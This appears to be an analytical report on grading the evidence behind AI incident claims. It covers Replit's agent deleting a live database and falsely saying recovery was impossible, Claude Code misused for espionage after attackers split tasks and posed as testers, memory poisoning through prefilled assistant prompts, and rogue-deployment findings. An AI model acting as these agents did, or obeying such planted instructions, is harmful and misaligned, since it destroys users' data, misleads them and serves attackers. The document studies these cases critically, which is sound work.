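Confidence is best understood as describing the basis of a judgment, not the chance that it is wrong. Suppose a company knows that 99% of its agent's sessions involve no deletion, and someone asks about a session that nobody has examined. That session is 99% likely to have had no deletion, but reading the log could easily overturn that judgment. If someone reads the log and finds no deletion, the new judgment is much harder to overturn, even if the rounded probability is still 99%. The British definition of confidence allows for this difference because it includes how susceptible a judgment is to change.

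The reply shows that a very high probability can rest on little evidence. Readers tend to treat "low confidence" as a reason to lower the probability, so it would be clearer to write instead that the figure comes from past sessions and that nobody has checked this one.

The reply also doesn't cover doubts about whether the 99% is correct. Suppose that figure assumes the log is complete, but there is a 20% chance that it isn't, in which case the probability of a deletion is 60%. The overall probability is then 0.8 × 99% + 0.2 × 60%, or about 91%. The assessor should report 91% and explain the doubt, instead of reporting 99% with low confidence.

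A confidence rating is most informative when the stated probability is near 50%. An assessor might give a probability of 50% because there is strong evidence on both sides or because there is no evidence. Further research is much more likely to change the estimate substantially in the second case.

### Rewriting two statements from 2026

The terms and ranges below come from Directive 203. The probabilities are illustrations, since neither organization has published any for these claims.

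METR concluded from its pilot study of four AI companies that their internal agents "plausibly had the means, motive, and opportunity to start small rogue deployments". A rogue deployment is a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. "Plausibly" is not on any of the four scales. It could mean a 10% or a 70% chance, and it is unclear whether the word applies to all four companies. It also covers three conditions. If means, motive and opportunity were independent, with probabilities of 90%, 40% and 80%, each might seem plausible, but the chance of all three would be 29%.

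METR discussed the conditions separately in its report, and Kent would have accepted a word without odds if the evidence could not support any. A more informative version would separate what the agents could do from what they would try to do:

> It is likely (55–80%) that in February and March 2026 an agent at one or more of the companies could have started a small rogue deployment if it had tried. Confidence in this judgment is moderate because METR tested the models itself but relied on the companies for information about their monitoring. It is unlikely (20–45%) that any of these agents would have tried during ordinary work. Confidence in this judgment is low because behaviour in tests may not carry over to internal use.

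After its agents targeted real people during a hacking exercise, AISI wrote that it "cannot yet say how likely such behaviour is in different contexts". This is a proper use of a refusal to estimate, and much better than calling the behaviour "possible" elsewhere and leaving readers to guess the odds. But it leaves open whether AISI had no idea at all or could at least say whether the behaviour would be more or less common in ordinary use. The IPCC guidance covers this situation, allowing writers to state the direction of a difference when they don't know its size:

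> Mythos 5 very likely (80–95%) takes such actions in a smaller share of ordinary sessions than in the exercise, where it did so in 9 of 43 runs, because ordinary tasks seldom involve hacking and public products have misuse filters. Confidence in this judgment is moderate because the exercise included no ordinary tasks.

This version still gives no rate for ordinary use, because the exercise could not supply one.

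### "No evidence" and evidence of absence

"No evidence" of a failure can mean that investigators searched thoroughly and found nothing, or that nobody looked. Only the first is evidence of absence, and its strength depends on how likely the search was to find the failure. Suppose there is a 20% chance that an agent has broken into an outside system, and that the search never raises a false alarm. Finding nothing lowers that chance to about 2% if the search would detect 90% of break-ins, but only to about 18% if it would detect 10%.

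| Search | Chance of a break-in after finding nothing | Accurate wording |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | Nobody has looked for a break-in |
| One that would find 30% of break-ins | 15% | A limited search found no break-in |
| One that would find 95% of break-ins | 1% | A search that would probably have found a break-in did not find one |

All three situations fit the words "no evidence of a break-in", though the probability ranges from 20% to 1%.

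AISI's incident report contains two statements of this kind, with different support. The first is that there is "no clear indication of similar activity outside of testing scenarios". AISI describes how it searched its own test runs, but not any search of customers' sessions, whose records developers usually hold. The words "clear" and "similar" also leave room for weak signs and milder cases. An accurate version would be:

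AISI has not reported searching ordinary use for similar activity, so it does not estimate the likelihood that any has occurred. Confidence in any estimate would be low until developers search their own records.

The second is that the investigation found no resulting real-world harm. This has a better basis, because AISI reviewed the full set of runs, contacted affected parties and worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind. It could be rewritten as:

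> The agents' actions very likely (80–95%) caused no serious harm. Confidence in this judgment is moderate. A maintainer rejected the malicious code and AISI reviewed every run, but people the agents contacted may not have noticed or reported a problem.

Developers' statements need the same treatment. Anthropic's statement about its search of 481 million transcripts covered only severe incidents, so a rewritten version should keep that limit:

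> The transcripts likely (55–80%) contain no fifth incident as serious as the four known ones. Confidence in this judgment is moderate. The search was large and found all four known cases, but Anthropic already knew about those cases and ran the search itself.

OpenAI said that the Hugging Face incident had not affected its products or its customers' data. This is a stronger claim than saying that it knew of no effect, so it needs evidence that an effect would have been visible, such as complete access logs for the customer database. If OpenAI had only checked partial logs and found no signs of access, "found no sign that the incident affected" would be more accurate than "the incident did not affect".

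## Three claims graded from start to finish, and what each grade justifies

Grading every part of a claim on one form makes it easier to see which part is weak. The form below combines existing tools from intelligence analysis, software security and medicine. It is not an established standard, and nobody has tested whether it makes judgments more accurate.

| Line | Question |
|---|---|
| Exact claim | What happened, leaving motive and harm as separate claims? |
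| Source and report | How reliable is the source, and how credible is this report? |
| Stage | Has it happened in tests, in real use, or with documented harm? |
| Test or record | Was the test sound, or is the record authentic and complete? |
| Carry-over | Does the finding apply to ordinary use of current products? |
| Reporting bias | Why did this case become public when others did not? |
| Likelihood | How probable is the claim? |
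| Confidence | How good is the basis for that probability? |
| What would change the grade | Which record or test would settle the doubt? |

The completed forms below use the Admiralty Code to grade sources and reports, and the terms of US Directive 203 for likelihood. Another rater could dispute any of the grades. The letters, which grade the sources, are especially rough because there is no tally of how often these sources' earlier claims held up.

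### Replit's deleted database

The first claim is that Replit's coding agent deleted a live database in July 2025 and misled its user, Jason Lemkin. Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was trying out the agent in what NDTV describes as a 12-day coding experiment. On 18 July, he wrote on X that the agent had deleted his company's database during a freeze on changes.

The deletion itself is well supported. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote on 20 July that the agent had deleted data from the production database, and called this unacceptable. Replit had its own records and a strong interest in denying the story. Masad was responding to Lemkin's post and promised a postmortem to find out exactly what had happened, so he may have relied partly on Lemkin's account. But his staff had spent the weekend working on fixes, and a company is unlikely to admit such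 a failure without checking.

Lemkin recovered the data manually, according to Fortune (2025), and he wrote in his own posts, which LatestLY reproduces, that Replit's rollback function had worked after all. Yet OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry in a public incident monitor, describes "permanent data loss". Kumar and colleagues list the event in their registry as real data loss, which is accurate if a temporary loss counts. The documented harm is therefore that Lemkin's work was interrupted and he was without his data for a time.

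The agent also falsely told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. The Stack quotes what appears to be Replit's documentation, which states that a rollback covers database changes. Lemkin did restore the data, which is better evidence because documentation can be wrong.

It is much less likely that the agent lied on purpose. Fortune reports that Lemkin thought it might have made up its answer or might not have known about the recovery options. The answer also made the damage look worse than it was, whereas an agent trying to hide a mistake would make the damage look smaller. A lie could still have had some other purpose, but ignorance is the simpler explanation.

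The agent's "confession" adds almost no evidence, because a model can produce such answers to fit the question. Tom's Hardware reports that when Lemkin asked the agent about its reasons, it said in one answer that it had "panicked instead of thinking". When asked for a score, it rated the catastrophe 95 out of 100. Its claim to have destroyed "months of work" is also hard to reconcile with a 12-day experiment.

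According to the OECD entry, the agent also fabricated data to cover up its error. The entry's summary is AI-generated, so this claim needs to be traced to Lemkin's posts or the project's files. The dates would matter most, because if the fabricated data existed before the deletion, the agent could not have created it to hide the deletion.

Replit's response should be graded separately. Masad announced that the company was separating development databases from live ones, improving rollbacks and adding a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. Separating the databases directly addresses the cause he described. The announcement is evidence of what Replit intended to do, but only a test could establish how well the changes work.

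| | Deletion | False statement | Deliberate lie | Replit's fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact claim | The agent deleted live data, which Lemkin later recovered | It wrongly told him that recovery was impossible | It knew that recovery was possible | The changes prevent a repeat |
| Source and report | F1 | F2 | F4 | F3 |
| Stage | Real use, temporary harm | Real use | Not established | Announcement |
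| Test or record | Matching accounts from user and company | User's posts and apparent documentation | The agent's own answers | Chief executive's post |
| Carry-over | Weaker after the fix | Unknown for newer models | Unknown | Replit only |
| Reporting bias | Prominent user, dramatic loss | Same | Lying makes a better story | Companies publicize repairs |
| Likelihood | Almost certain (95–99%) | Very likely (80–95%) | Very unlikely (5–20%) | Likely (55–80%) |
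| Confidence | High | Moderate | Low | Low |
| What would change the grade | Database logs showing another cause | The full session | Reruns that show the agent the recovery instructions | An outside test |

The grade for the deletion does not establish how often such failures happen. Users who restored their data with one click had little reason to post about it, and the number of Replit sessions in which a deletion could have happened is not public.

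### The espionage campaign that used Claude Code

In the second claim, the agent did what its operators wanted. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September 2025. Anthropic said a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code against about 30 organizations, including technology companies and government agencies. The company confirmed "a handful" of successful break-ins.

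Claude looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tested stolen passwords and sorted stolen data. People chose the targets and approved important steps, such as the move from scanning a network to attacking it. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

That estimate is hard to interpret because "work" could mean several things. Anthropic inferred it from the number, speed and pattern of requests, but did not publish the calculation. In its two examples, Claude worked for one to four hours while a person worked for two to ten minutes, and for two to six hours while a person worked for five to 20 minutes. Pairing the low ends of these ranges, and then the high ends, gives people about 3% to 5% of the total time. Their share of the decisions to escalate would be far higher, because they approved each one.

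The estimate also leaves out the work of building the software that directed Claude. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that people had built this framework and that building it was the hardest part. He still thought the operation would otherwise have needed a team of about ten.

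Anthropic applied the figure more broadly as it repeated it. The full report applies it to tactical work, while Anthropic's web summary applies it to "the campaign". In December, Anthropic's Logan Graham told Congress that the figure was 80% to 90% of the human tasks needed for an effective attack, according to IAPP's *US House subcommittees explore cybersecurity implications of AI, quantum computing*. All three versions come from the same company, so the repetition does not corroborate the figure.

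Other details changed too. The web summary first gave the peak speed as thousands of requests per second. A day later, Anthropic corrected this to thousands of requests in total, often several per second. CyberScoop reported that the group had used Claude to breach at least 30 organizations, although Anthropic had claimed only a few successes among about 30 targets.

#### The missing technical indicators

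Critics' main complaint was that the report contained no indicators of compromise, which are traces of an attack such as the addresses of the attackers' computers or the tools they used. As Murray (2025) explains in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, other organizations can search for these traces to learn whether they are victims of the same campaign. A match would also have provided evidence from outside Anthropic.

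The security researcher Kevin Beaumont wrote on LinkedIn that the report gave defenders nothing to act on, and that the attackers' techniques were off-the-shelf and already detectable. Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks, but said readers still did not know how often people had intervened, or which tasks AI had sped up compared with standard tools.

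Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it. His reply weakens the suspicion that no indicators existed, but it doesn't help readers who can't see them. It would help considerably if one of the recipients said publicly that it had found matching traces.

Another objection was that the story was implausible. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* quotes Dan Tentler of the security company Phobos Group, who refused to believe that attackers could get models to do things nobody else could. Anthropic said the attackers had split the operation into innocent-looking tasks and posed as employees of a security firm doing defensive tests. Anthropic also acknowledged in its report that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them,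 for example by claiming to have passwords that did not work. It would have had little reason to include this if it wanted only to advertise its model.

The evidence for Chinese state involvement is mostly private. Klein cited overlaps with the infrastructure and behaviour of earlier Chinese groups, and targets that suited China's Ministry of State Security. The operators also mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. These hours are weak evidence, since many people in the region work them and an impostor could copy them. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that a Chinese state group would use a closely monitored American model, though she suggested the group might have wanted to be noticed.

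Anthropic expressed "high confidence" in the attribution based on the evidence it had. Readers who have seen only a summary of that evidence should report lower confidence.

#### What later attacks add

The general claim that attackers can use AI agents to run much of a break-in became far more credible with evidence from 2026. The most detailed record comes from Mexico, where one operator compromised nine government agencies between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026. According to Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026), investigators recovered materials from the attacker's servers documenting 1,088 prompts and 5,317 AI-executed commands across 34 sessions.

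That is about five commands for every prompt. If each prompt and command counts as one action, the AI's share is 83%, close to Anthropic's estimate for the earlier campaign. The similarity means little, because this method counts a prompt containing a crucial decision the same as a trivial command. But here the underlying counts are public, so readers can see what the percentage measures.

The Mexican case also has some confirmation from a second company. The security firm Gambit published the findings. *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a news report that Anthropic investigated Gambit's claims, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts. Claude at first warned the user about malicious intent but eventually complied, which answers part of Tentler's objection.

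Victims and governments have since reported similar attacks. The European Commission confirmed an "AI-generated cyber campaign" whose first signs it had detected on 22 October 2026 (Martin, 2026, *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool*). The FBI had warned a week earlier that criminals and states were using ARTEX, a free AI hacking framework, and that some intruders had gained privileged access in under three hours. POLITICO reported that the Commission's attackers had also used ARTEX, but the Commission did not name the tool.

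Britain's National Cyber Security Centre saw a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks from September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The agency added that the weaknesses were not new and that the tools gave attackers no new capabilities. This supports Beaumont's point about familiar techniques, but they can still do more damage when an agent applies them quickly and cheaply.

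Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the 2025 operating model had spread to every class of attacker the company investigated. It names the malware in one Russian-linked operation and cites a Microsoft report on the same method of theft. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so the cases do not indicate how common such attacks are.

These later cases show that Anthropic's account of the 2025 campaign was plausible, but they don't confirm details such as who was behind the attack or how much of it Claude carried out.

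| | Real break-ins | AI did most of the work | State link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact claim | Attackers used Claude Code to enter several organizations' systems | Claude did over half of the technical work after people chose the targets | A Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible |
| Source and report | C2 | C3 | C3 |
| Stage | Observed exploitation with reported data theft | Same | Not applicable |
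| Test or record | Anthropic's logs, not public | An estimate without its calculation | Partly secret evidence |
| Carry-over | Strong: other attackers have since used similar methods | Moderate: similar division of work in Mexico | None |
| Reporting bias | Anthropic sees only its own models | Greater autonomy attracts more attention | State involvement attracts more attention |
| Likelihood | Very likely (80–95%) | Likely (55–80%) | Likely (55–80%) |
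| Confidence | Moderate | Low | Low |
| What would change the grade | Confirmation from a victim | Sample logs and a definition of "work" | Matching indicators from another investigator |

The grade is a C because the record of earlier threat reports is short and outsiders could check few of their findings. Check Point's review gives a broader reason to expect missing cases, because every operation in it came to light through attackers' mistakes or AI companies' monitoring of their own services. Victims' defences caught none of them. Attackers who run a model on their own machines and secure their servers would probably not appear in such a review.

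If the break-ins are 90% likely, the AI's share is 70% likely given the break-ins, and the state link is 75% likely given both, the whole headline claim is about 47% likely.

### Memory poisoning in AI assistants

The third claim is that attackers poison the memory of AI assistants. Many assistants store facts and preferences between conversations, and in memory poisoning, an outsider gets an assistant to store something that will influence its later answers. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that companies were doing this with "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Clicking a button opened the user's assistant with a prefilled request to write a summary and remember the company as a trusted source.

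Microsoft reviewed AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies. The companies were in finance, health, legal services and other industries, and one sold security products. Microsoft also traced the practice to free tools that their makers advertise as a way to promote websites.

Calling these companies "attackers" is questionable, because Microsoft wrote that every case involved a legitimate business, not a threat actor. By that description, the cases might not reach the top ATLAS level, which requires a threat actor. But the companies did try to influence people's assistants without clearly telling those people, which counts as an attempted attack if the definition depends on conduct rather than reputation.

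The attempts are well documented, but their effects are not. For a link to do harm, a user has to click it, the assistant has to store the instruction, the assistant's later advice has to change, and the user has to act on that advice. Microsoft did not report how many clicks the links received. It demonstrated the storage step with an invented website, which then appeared in an assistant's memory as a trusted source. It did not measure any change in the advice real users received.

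Microsoft's examples of harm were hypothetical. In one, a finance chief commits millions to a cloud provider because of an instruction planted weeks earlier. Microsoft then wrote "This isn't a thought experiment", but the evidence it gave showed real attempts to plant recommendations, not a real finance chief who lost money.

Success also varied by assistant and over time. Microsoft had added protections to its assistant, Copilot, and could no longer reproduce several previously reported behaviours. A demonstration that succeeded in 2025 might therefore fail on a current product, while another company's assistant might still be vulnerable.

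OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), another AI-generated entry, omits these limits. It states that the hidden instructions led to biased recommendations and implicates over 50 companies, whereas Microsoft had counted about 50 prompts from 31 companies. Counting the OECD entry as a second source would add these two errors without corroborating the claim.

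| | Planted links | Stored instructions | Changed advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact claim | Companies planted instructions for assistants to remember | At least one real user's assistant stored one | At least one real user received biased advice as a result |
| Source and report | B2 | B3 | B3 |
| Stage | Observed attempts | Demonstrated | Not established |
| Test or record | Real links, with anonymized examples | Demonstration with an invented site | Invented scenarios |
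| Carry-over | Direct: the links were in ordinary email | Depends on the assistant and date | Unknown |
| Reporting bias | Search covered email and certain keywords | Users seldom check stored memories | Users would rarely notice |
| Likelihood | Almost certain (95–99%) | Very likely (80–95%) | Likely (55–80%) |
| Confidence | High | Moderate | Low |
| What would change the grade | Evidence that Microsoft misread the links | Memory checks after recorded clicks | A comparison of advice with and without the instruction |

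Microsoft gets a B because it has a long public record of security research, but it also sells products that detect such links. The last two likelihoods are fairly high because each claim is true if even one of the many people who use assistants was affected. They do not mean that biased advice is common, or that anyone lost money.

Microsoft published searches that its customers can use to find these links and the people who clicked on them. A customer could then check what the assistant has stored in memory for those people. To measure the effect of the planted instruction, the customer could repeatedly ask the same product questions of two copies of an assistant, one with the instruction and one without. A difference in how often they recommended the company it promotes would be much better evidence than more examples of links.

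### How much evidence a decision needs

A claim does not have to be almost certain before it justifies a precaution. Suppose a precaution costs C and would fully prevent a loss of L that otherwise has a probability p. The expected loss without the precaution is p × L, so the precaution is worthwhile when:

p > C ÷ L

Here p is the chance that the person deciding will suffer a loss, not the chance that a published claim is true. The costs and losses below are invented.

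| Case | Precaution | Cost | Loss prevented | Worthwhile above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted database | Keep the agent away from live data | $2,000 a year | $100,000 | 2% a year |
| Espionage | Find and replace exposed passwords and keys | $50,000 a year | $5 million | 1% a year |
| Poisoned memory | Ask again with memory off before a large purchase | $10 | $50,000 | 0.02% per purchase |

Lemkin's case shows that losing the database is possible, but not how likely it is. A company that runs 1,000 agent sessions a year would pass the 2% threshold if a destructive deletion happened in more than about one session in 50,000. Since deletions have happened in real use, many companies could reasonably take the precaution without waiting for a measured rate.

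Whether a company should replace its passwords hardly depends on the disputed parts of Anthropic's espionage report, such as whether Claude did 50% or 90% of the work in 2025. Human attackers and AI agents can both use exposed passwords, so the relevant probability is the chance of a break-in by anyone who would use them.

Microsoft's evidence on memory poisoning can't establish that one purchase in 5,000 would go wrong, but the check is so cheap that a cautious buyer might do it anyway. Turning off memory for all staff would not be worthwhile, however likely the loss, if it cost $200,000 a year in lost time and prevented a single $50,000 loss.

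The rule assumes that the decision-maker cares only about average costs. A small company might pay more than the expected loss to avoid bankruptcy. Many precautions also work only some of the time. A precaution that prevents half of the losses is worthwhile only at twice the probability required for one that prevents them all.

Some decisions need stronger evidence because a mistake would harm somebody else. A 55–80% chance that a Chinese state group was responsible is a good reason for a security team to study that group's methods, but a poor basis for sanctions. The evidence against Replit's agent justifies restricting its permissions, but not telling customers that it lied on purpose.

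### The dispute over evidence and regulation

Regulators face a harder version of this problem, because a rule affects many people and judging it often requires evidence that companies hold. The *International AI Safety Report* calls this the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early on limited evidence may adopt ineffective or unnecessary measures, but waiting for strong evidence may leave society unprepared for the harm.

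Senator Chris Murphy responded to Anthropic's espionage report by calling for urgent regulation. The Stack reported that the AI researcher Yann LeCun then told Murphy he was being played by people who wanted "regulatory capture," in which an industry shapes rules for its own benefit. LeCun was concerned that alarming but doubtful studies would lead to rules that shut out freely available models, which compete with those of companies like Anthropic.

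Legislators have good reasons to ask for stronger evidence before imposing restrictions. Outsiders could not check much of the espionage report, and its publisher had a commercial interest in the rules that might follow. Badly aimed rules also burden developers who have done nothing wrong, and legislators may be slow to repeal them. Public summaries can also mislead legislators. One who relied on the OECD entries would have wrongly believed that Lemkin's data was gone for good and that over 50 companies had biased people's assistants.

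Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that a high standard of proof can delay needed action. AI companies control much of the information about their systems, so a lack of public evidence may partly result from a lack of rules requiring disclosure. They compare current calls for more evidence with the tobacco and fossil fuel industries' use of scientific uncertainty to postpone regulation. They recommend starting with rules that produce evidence, such as documentation requirements, independent assessments and incident reporting.

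The comparison with tobacco is limited because tobacco companies disputed evidence that was already strong, whereas the evidence on some AI risks really is weak. Missing evidence also can't justify every restriction, since anyone could then defend a rule by pointing to harms that nobody has looked for. The argument from missing evidence works best for disclosure rules, which are usually less burdensome than restrictions and can show whether restrictions are needed.

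Many people on both sides could accept such rules. In these three cases, the rules might have required Replit to publish its postmortem, Anthropic to show its evidence to an independent assessor, and assistant developers to report how often outsiders' instructions enter users' saved memories. The two sides' main disagreement is whether to restrict products or uses before such information is available.

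Disclosure also has drawbacks. The European Commission defended its delay in announcing the October attack by saying that publicity could make its defences less effective. Private sharing is a partial answer because it helps defenders find attacks, but the public still can't check the claims. At the hearing where Graham testified, Representative Shri Thanedar called for a ten-year extension of a law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026).

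The espionage case shows both sides of the dilemma. In November 2025, there was little public evidence that attackers could use agents this way, as critics rightly said. Much better evidence arrived within a few months, but it came from the break-ins at nine Mexican agencies. It is unclear whether any rule adopted in November could have stopped an attacker who began in late December.
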